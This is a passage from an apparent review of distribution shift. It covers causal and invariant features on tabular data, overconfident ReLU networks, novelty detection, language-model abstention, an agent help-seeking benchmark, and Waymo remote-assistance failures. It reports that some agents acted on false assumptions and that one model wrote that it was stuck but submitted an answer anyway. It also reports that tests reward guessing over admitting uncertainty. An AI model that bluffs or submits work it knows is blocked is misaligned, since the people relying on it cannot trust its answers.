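Balancing can work because the relation between image and label stays the same within each group. In many tabular datasets about people, the relation between features and label, p(y|x), seems to lack that stability. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 combinations of model and settings on natural shifts in five tabular datasets. They found that a change in p(y|x) was the main problem in 80% of the 169 pairs of training and target data. They say that existing benchmarks concentrate on covariate shift without stating it, so conclusions from them may not carry over.

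In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute such changes to variables missing from the data. Suppose a table records people's jobs and education but not local wages. Among nurses with a degree, 70% might earn more than a certain amount in one state and 40% in another. A model trained in the first state will give the wrong probability in the second. Importance weighting can't correct this, because the two groups of nurses look identical in the table. Selecting more stable features can't correct it either, because no recorded feature explains the difference.

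*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the 2023 paper, reports that robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones on these datasets. For DRO, the type of model and its settings affected performance more than the set of distributions the opponent could choose from.

A few labels from the new population can help here too. Zeng and colleagues wrote out each row of a table as text and used a language model to turn it into numerical features. Those features alone made models more robust only in some cases, but models trained on them needed as few as 32 labelled examples to adapt well to a new population. The study covered 7,650 pairs of training and target data and 22 algorithms.

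### Causal features against all features

The theory behind invariance predicts, more specifically, that a model that uses only the causes of the label should perform better in new environments than one that uses all available features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of which came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

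They sorted each task's features by their relation to the label, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They added obesity and diet to a wider "arguably causal" set, because diabetes can also affect them. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

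In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the training environments and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models when the environment changed. Models that used the wider set of arguably causal features did better than those that used only the strictly causal ones, and adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and similar methods generally did about as well as ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal features, though only eight of the tasks had enough training environments to run these methods.

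Some of these comparisons were very uneven. For predicting deaths in hospital, the strict set had 5 features and the full set had 7,491, so the full set's higher accuracy is unsurprising. It is more damaging that causal models lost at least as much accuracy under shift, because losing less was supposed to be their advantage. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems, but conclude that data of this kind rarely satisfy the assumptions, and that supporters of causal methods now have to produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed.

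Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets on which they saw the largest gaps. Many features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were the ones whose relation to the label changed most between environments. Many of the other features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features were wrongly classed as causal or that unrecorded variables affected their relation to the label, so the study did not test features that were both causal and stable.

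They also simulated data in which the causal model wins. A simplified version is

y = x + s·r + noise,

where x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength s is 1 in training and may differ in use. A model that has learned y = x + r has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², while a model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². If s stays at 1, using both features is better, with an error of 1 against 2. If s reverses to −1, using only x is better, with an error of 2 against 5. The two models are equal at s = ½, so the second feature has to lose more than half of its strength before dropping it pays. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in their own simulations, where causal features came out ahead only under a strong shift. (The formula treats r as an input to y, which makes it look like a cause as well. The example is really about stable and unstable features.)

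This reply defends the theory but implies that it is less useful in practice. If careful researchers with access to the medical and social literature can't tell which features will be stable, a developer probably can't either. Machlanski and colleagues themselves say that the contribution of causal ideas "cannot be reduced to just principles for feature selection".

### Wrong shifts, too few environments, or pretraining

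Supporters of invariance can object that the benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. This is a fair objection to DomainBed, since p(y|x) probably stays the same in six of its seven datasets. It is a weaker objection to the tabular studies, where p(y|x) often changes and special methods still gain nothing. However, these methods need a specific kind of change in p(y|x), in which some features keep their relation to the label while others lose much of theirs.

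Deliberate interventions can produce such a shift. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulated the prediction of lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Models with all three features predicted slightly better in a second observational study, but models with only smoking and diet predicted better in a simulated randomised trial, which assigns exposures at random. Because the data were simulated, the result shows that such cases are possible, not that they are common.

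Another reply is that the benchmarks have too few environments, since Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features. A shortage of environments may well explain the result on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals. But IRM did worse than plain training on two WILDS datasets with many more environments. It scored 15.1 against 31.0 on the wildlife task, which has over 200 training cameras, and 64.3% against 67.9% on a code-completion task with over 5,300 training repositories. However, each of these environments contributes few examples (about 630 photographs per camera, spread over 182 species), and Kamath and colleagues showed that sampling noise can undermine IRM's test of invariance. So these results are evidence against the claim that more environments are enough, but they don't show how IRM would do with many large ones.

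The third reply is that pretraining may hide IRM's benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of their seven datasets, and those networks may already have learned features that work across environments, leaving IRM little to add. They used a small network of a different design on the other two datasets, Coloured MNIST and rotated digits. IRM had an advantage on Coloured MNIST, but on the rotated digits both IRM and plain training scored about 98%, which left little room for improvement. Camelyon17 is a better test because Koh and colleagues trained their networks on it from scratch. IRM still did not beat plain training there, so pretraining can't explain that result, though it may explain some of the others.

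### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a natural shift and first establish that a single rule predicts well in every environment. Researchers could start by training a reference model on labelled data from all the environments, including the test ones. If no single model does well in all of them, there is no invariant rule for an invariance method to find, and only new labels or new variables will help. Even a reference model that does well everywhere might be using a different rule in each environment. If the environments are hospitals, for example, it could infer the hospital from the input and apply a separate rule there. The researchers would therefore also have to check that one rule that doesn't depend on the hospital works in all of them.

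They would then train models with plain training and with methods built for shift, using dozens of environments with thousands of examples each, both from scratch and from a pretrained network. Every method would get the same number of tuning attempts, without access to the test environments. They would use several test environments, because Camelyon17 shows how much results can depend on one hospital. If IRM or a successor closed a good part of the gap to the reference model on several such datasets, it would meet Nastl and Hardt's demand. If plain training did as well even though a single stable rule existed, the case for inferring invariance from environments would be very weak.

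For a developer, the comparison should also include the effort of labelling data. One slide from the new hospital raised accuracy by 12 points, and 32 labelled rows were enough to adapt some tabular models. A method that uses no data from the new environment is most valuable when developers can't get even that much before deploying the model.

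## Can a model tell when an input is new?

Novelty detection and asking for help don't require data from the new environment, so developers can use them from the first day. Both need a signal, when an input arrives, that the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

Novelty is an imperfect signal that a model will make a mistake. A network trained only on cats and trucks may confidently classify a dog as a cat, but one trained only on photographs may classify a sketch correctly, in which case passing the sketch to a human wastes time.

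### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, give high-confidence predictions on extreme inputs, where confidence should be low. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

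Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in the same region. There, the gap between the highest class score and any other is

gap = αg + c,

where g and c are constants and g is positive. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which approaches 100% as α grows. If g = 0.5 and c = 0, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

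Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. With a constant of 10, the network in the example still reaches 99.3% confidence at α = 100. Letting the model abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence on these inputs is high. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a related result for very wide ReLU networks, whose predictions become linear along any direction from the origin. Such a network, trained on y = x² between 0 and 1, would eventually continue in a straight line outside that range.

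The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also doesn't cover every type of classifier. For example, a radial basis function network calculates its scores from the distances to training examples. Far from the data, all its scores shrink to zero, so every class is equally probable.

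Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. The networks could still make high-confidence predictions on slightly altered noise, so the researchers searched around each noise image for the version that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, and accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

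### Drift towards a constant answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite pattern on real images. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards one constant answer, usually close to the one that would minimise the average training loss if the network couldn't see the input. For an ordinary classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each class.

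They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how much the shifted data differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions usually were to the constant.

A network's layers respond strongly to a narrow range of patterns that were common in training. A strange input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that the layers add whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best single answer to give for every input.

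This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks, because the theorem concerns any pattern, familiar or not, as its magnitude grows, whereas Kang and colleagues studied new patterns at ordinary magnitudes. In a network without biases, a strange image might produce a gap of 0.05 between two class scores, giving a confidence of 51%. Multiplying every pixel by 100 would raise the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, but cameras do not produce pixel values that large.

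The drift has exceptions. Images that an adversary had altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network trained to estimate age moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Showing a dog to a network trained on cats and trucks may be a similar case, since dogs share many features with cats.

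The result for Amazon reviews, one of the eight, is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

### When the default is safe

Drift helps only if the constant answer is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues set a task with ten classes in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. If it ignores the image, the expected reward for naming any class is

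0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more and more often. An ordinary classifier drifts towards 10% for every class, but it still names whichever class is slightly ahead, so it never abstained.

On four datasets, the two methods earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the method that predicts rewards increasingly outperformed the other as the shift grew. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a developer could also make an ordinary classifier abstain when its confidence is below 80%, the threshold that Chow's rule gives for these rewards. Kang and colleagues used a threshold only for an ideal reference model, which they had calibrated on the shifted data.

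The frequency of each label matters too. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. A model earns 1 point for sending a healthy patient home, loses 4 for sending an ill patient home and scores 0 for calling a doctor. If the model ignores the X-ray, sending a patient home has an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95. Drift on a strange X-ray would therefore push the model towards sending the patient home. The penalty for sending an ill patient home would have to exceed 99 points before calling a doctor became the default.

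### Why house numbers look more probable than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging improbable inputs can fail completely. They trained generative models, which estimate the probability density of inputs, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then used them to score images of house numbers.

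The density a model assigns to an image can be measured in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a code based on the model needs to store each colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher density. The Glow model needed 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

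Two other kinds of generative model ranked the images the same way, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did give CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, so the failure occurs in only one direction.

The cause seems to be the lower contrast of the house-number images. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so data packed closely around the centre get a higher density than the data the curve describes. To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues moved every pixel closer to middle grey, and the density rose for both sets. Images of a single colour had the highest density.

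The input with the highest probability density can also be one that never occurs in practice. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Real sequences have about 600 heads, because vastly more of the possible sequences have about that many.

A detector could therefore flag unusually high densities as well as low ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that a typical input can be defined in several ways, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. Their more basic objection is that the ideal score compares how probable an input is among novel inputs with how probable it is among familiar ones, and a model of the familiar inputs estimates only the second probability.

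Making a density model more accurate can make it worse at detecting novelty. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be novel, and its AUROC is 0.86. An inaccurate model that places the familiar values far to the left of 0 reaches 0.92, because it ranks values further to the right as more novel.

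### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to scores based on classifiers. A new input can have familiar features and get a confident label, so neither distance nor confidence will reveal that it is new.

One experiment used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as new inputs to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Training hadn't required the network to learn any features that separate dogs from cats, just as it hadn't required the CoinRun agent to represent the coin.

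To test how well features can separate familiar images from novel ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, since nobody would have the novel images in advance. On a difficult set of images from classes outside ImageNet, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on web images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

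Existing scores detect novel inputs less well than the model's features allow, partly because they give weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of novel images, the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the novel images to select these features, and features chosen for one set could make detection worse on others.

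Confidence scores were also unreliable for detecting novel images. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of novel ones on average. Confidence was no better than chance at separating striped textures from familiar images. The networks also had low confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, and their scores separated these from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

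That last result is a failure of novelty detection, but not necessarily of abstention. If a photograph shows both a dog and a ball and the classifier can give only one label, low confidence is appropriate. Similarly, in a language experiment, a classifier of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. Those examples pose the same task with different sentences, so the classifier may answer many of them correctly. The dogs are stronger evidence because every label the network could give them was wrong.

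Training a model on examples of novel inputs has limits too. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of other images. In one study, it improved detection on most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% when known classes appeared under changed conditions. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses from a new scanner's images could therefore get a model that abstains more and diagnoses less accurately.

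### What a detector can learn in theory

A better learning method can't remove all these failures. Suppose familiar values lie evenly between 0 and 10, and half the inputs in use are novel. If the novel values lie evenly between 10 and 12, a detector that flags everything above 10 makes no mistakes. If they instead lie evenly between 8 and 12, that detector misses half of them, for an error rate of 25%. Flagging everything above 8 would lower the error rate to 10%. The training data are identical in both cases, so they can't determine which threshold is better.

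Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. In one such setting, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that a learner can succeed on every problem only if it can choose from all possible detectors, though the one that flags every input is optional. If any other detector is missing, there is a problem that only that detector would solve perfectly. The learner then has to balance missing novel inputs against flagging familiar ones, without having seen any novel inputs.

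These theorems require a method to succeed on every problem in a large class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples is enough for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the problem. Under the weaker, non-uniform standard, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for those cases. However, a developer who doesn't know which problem they face may not know when they have enough examples.

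### Ensembles as the shift grows

Disagreement within an ensemble is a more promising signal. Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several uncertainty estimation methods that need less computation. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and also tested models on text and online advertising data.

Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under slight shifts, but much less well under larger ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced categories at random, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction.

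Ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration on most tests. The exception was MNIST, where a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did best. Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so extra size alone probably doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. On newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about topics missing from training. On MNIST, most methods were highly confident when given letters instead of digits.

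Li and colleagues argue that this kind of uncertainty should fade as developers collect more data of a familiar kind, because the data determine the model's parameters more precisely. They showed this with a model that represented uncertainty only in the weights of its last, linear layer. With more training examples, its uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting novel images.

The argument is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Even unlimited data from the training distribution don't determine the right answer on inputs outside it, so networks with different random starting points can still disagree there. But they can also make the same mistake, as the five Glow models did with house numbers.

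### Language models and unanswerable questions

Language models learn from so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether a question is new to a model. It is more practical to test whether models decline questions they can't answer properly. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, combines 20 datasets of questions, many of which have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. For example, a question might ask how far a train travels in three hours without giving its speed.

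Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on questions about mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

One possible cause is how developers score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

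They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is above t. For a threshold of 80% the penalty is 4 points, which is the scoring that Kang and colleagues used. Such scoring removes the reward for bluffing, but it can't by itself make a model's estimate of p accurate on unfamiliar questions.

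### Agents with missing information

An agent may discover only halfway through a task that it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task. For instance, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick".

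The agents could question a language model that simulated a human. If a question was about a missing piece of information, the model supplied it. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. The reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks when they couldn't ask questions.

| Share of tasks solved within three attempts, and quality of questions (%) | With all information | When able to ask | Missing pieces found | Questions that were relevant |
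|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| **Software engineering** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
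| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

Trinh and colleagues summarise the results for both domains as a fall from 75–89% to 4–24%. This exaggerates how rarely agents notice that something is missing, because an agent passes only if it finds every missing piece. An agent that finds each of four pieces with an independent probability of 61% will find all four in only 14% of attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts is about 36%, close to Claude's 39.3% on database queries. The share of missing pieces found is a better measure of how often agents notice them, and it is still below 40% for every model on software tasks.

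Agents often had to start work before they could notice a problem. In database tasks, Claude found 61% of the missing pieces when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it saw only the task description.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions, and letting them ask questions changed this very little. Claude more often detected a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A language model sorted the failures into these classes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that some agents need a better rule for responding to signs of a problem more than a better way to detect them.

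Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of missing pieces of information it found. On new tasks, the trained model found more of the missing pieces, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software engineering, and vice versa.

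This is encouraging, but the evaluation used only 30 new tasks in each domain, and every task had something missing, so the model may have partly learned to always look for something to ask. The rewards also set a low threshold for asking. Even without the final reward, asking was worthwhile whenever a question had more than a 25% chance of being useful. An agent that works with a busy doctor would need a much higher threshold.

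Vague instructions are common in ordinary text, so noticing them is different from noticing an unfamiliar situation. Success on this benchmark wouldn't show that an agent can detect that the coin has moved in CoinRun.

### Testing for a usable signal

When a score is used to decide whether a model should abstain, researchers should test whether it predicts the model's errors, and report separately whether it detects novelty. The test should include strange inputs that the model gets right and ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. One team would fix the score and its threshold using only familiar data. A second team, without knowing which score was chosen, would then select many different shifts to test it on. The main result would be the share of errors caught when the model may pass, say, 5% of its inputs to a human.

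To find the cause of any failure, researchers could also train a powerful classifier, with labels from the shifted data, to predict the model's errors from its internal features. If this classifier predicts errors well on further examples but the fixed score doesn't, the features contain the necessary information but the score doesn't use it. If the classifier also does badly, a new score is unlikely to help, and developers probably need a model with different features.

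To test agents, the researchers would mix complete tasks with incomplete ones and vary the penalty for asking, so that an agent couldn't score well by always asking or always guessing. They would include unfamiliar situations as well as missing instructions, and use domains that weren't used to train the agent to ask. They would also need to repeat the test on new models, because training can change this behaviour. Reasoning training made models less likely to abstain, and rewarding useful questions made them better at seeking help.

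## Is the cautious action safe, and can people answer the questions?

Detecting a new situation prevents harm only if the system then does something safe. If it stops, it needs a safe place to stop. If it asks for help, someone has to answer correctly and in time, as the theorems about mentors assume. Driverless taxis show what happens when that assumption fails, and regulators and journalists have recorded many of their failures. Much of the record is about Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which carries passengers in several American cities.

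### Where a vehicle may drive and how it stops

Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a self-driving vehicle its operational design domain. It can specify roads, speeds, weather and times of day, for example city streets in any weather except snow. Keeping a vehicle inside its domain is a form of abstention that the company chooses in advance, without a novelty score. But this works only if someone has thought of the dangerous condition and the company knows when it applies.

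A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip, such as being parked at the kerb. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within set areas or conditions, and must cope with failures and stop safely without a human taking over.

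Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to have the SAE standard set a minimum requirement for how safe a stop must be. If a car waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a human who is ready to take over.

Moving to the side of the road can be dangerous too. In 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

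### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its plan before crossing, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog formed.

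Fortune reported that cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of an intersection, so other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident saw five crowded around the traffic light outside his flat. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Each of these requests may have been sensible on its own, but the blackout made many cars request help at once, and remote staff couldn't keep up. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

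Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer requests can matter as much as the speed. Answering a car in the middle of a jam doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for an answer. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that these can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would.

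Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks and does little for other emergencies, such as an earthquake, the example Koopman gave in a Cyprus Mail report. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

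### When requests outnumber answers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can immobilise a fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 remote helpers, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer up to 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car sends a request once every 100 minutes, so the helpers receive about 10 a minute and are idle three quarters of the time.

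During a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. The fleet now sends 50 requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 10 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog levels off when 800 cars are moving. Those cars send 800/20 = 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can answer. The other 200 cars are standing still, and each waits 200/40 = 5 minutes.

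| Each moving car asks once every | Cars waiting for an answer | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 800 | 20 minutes |

The fleet can look well staffed until requests exceed 40 a minute. Beyond that point, going from one request per car every 20 minutes to one every 10 triples the number of stranded cars. The model leaves out cars that ask for help because a stranded car is blocking them. Including them would raise the number further.

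Withdrawing 300 cars early would cut the requests to 35 a minute and prevent a lasting backlog, which supports Koopman's point about suspending the service sooner. This result also suggests that a design domain should limit the number of cars on the road according to how many requests they are likely to send in the conditions at the time. Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

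### School buses and a wrong answer

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for a school bus and then drove past while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained why in its recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, this precaution overrode the more important one of waiting for the bus, and some cars moved on because they calculated that they were in its way.

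Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, from 25 September to 14 November 2025. It finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after the update. Its count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The district twice asked Waymo to stop operating around the start and end of the school day.

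The incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not explain the helper's mistake.

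In this case the car had already taken the safe action, and asking for help led it to do something worse. If the software recognised buses more reliably, the car might not need to ask, but an update that only corrected the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented the error. Waymo could also require two helpers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each helper is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases. But two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake, and the extra checks would add to the queue in an emergency.

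Incidents continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March, when a car passed a bus that was loading children. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the 2025 update had been adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time and police don't issue a citation for every violation. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote helpers.

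### Why most alarms are false

As with the energy score, most alarms are false when novel inputs are rare, and these false alarms may also lead helpers to make mistakes. If one input in 1,000 is novel, a detector that flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real.

A helper who always answered "carry on" would be right 98% of the time but would miss every real problem. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. The assumed detection rate of 95% is also optimistic. With the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real at a 5% false-positive rate.

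Raising the alarm threshold shortens the queue but means more novel inputs are missed. It may be better to ask only when the answer could change what the car does and a mistake would be serious. The question about the school bus met both conditions, so a company that asks fewer trivial questions could give one like it more time or a second opinion.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop for such water. A better novelty detector would not have helped, because the car had no rule to stop when it detected such water.

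As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the design domain on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. These limits may not have been strict enough, because in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

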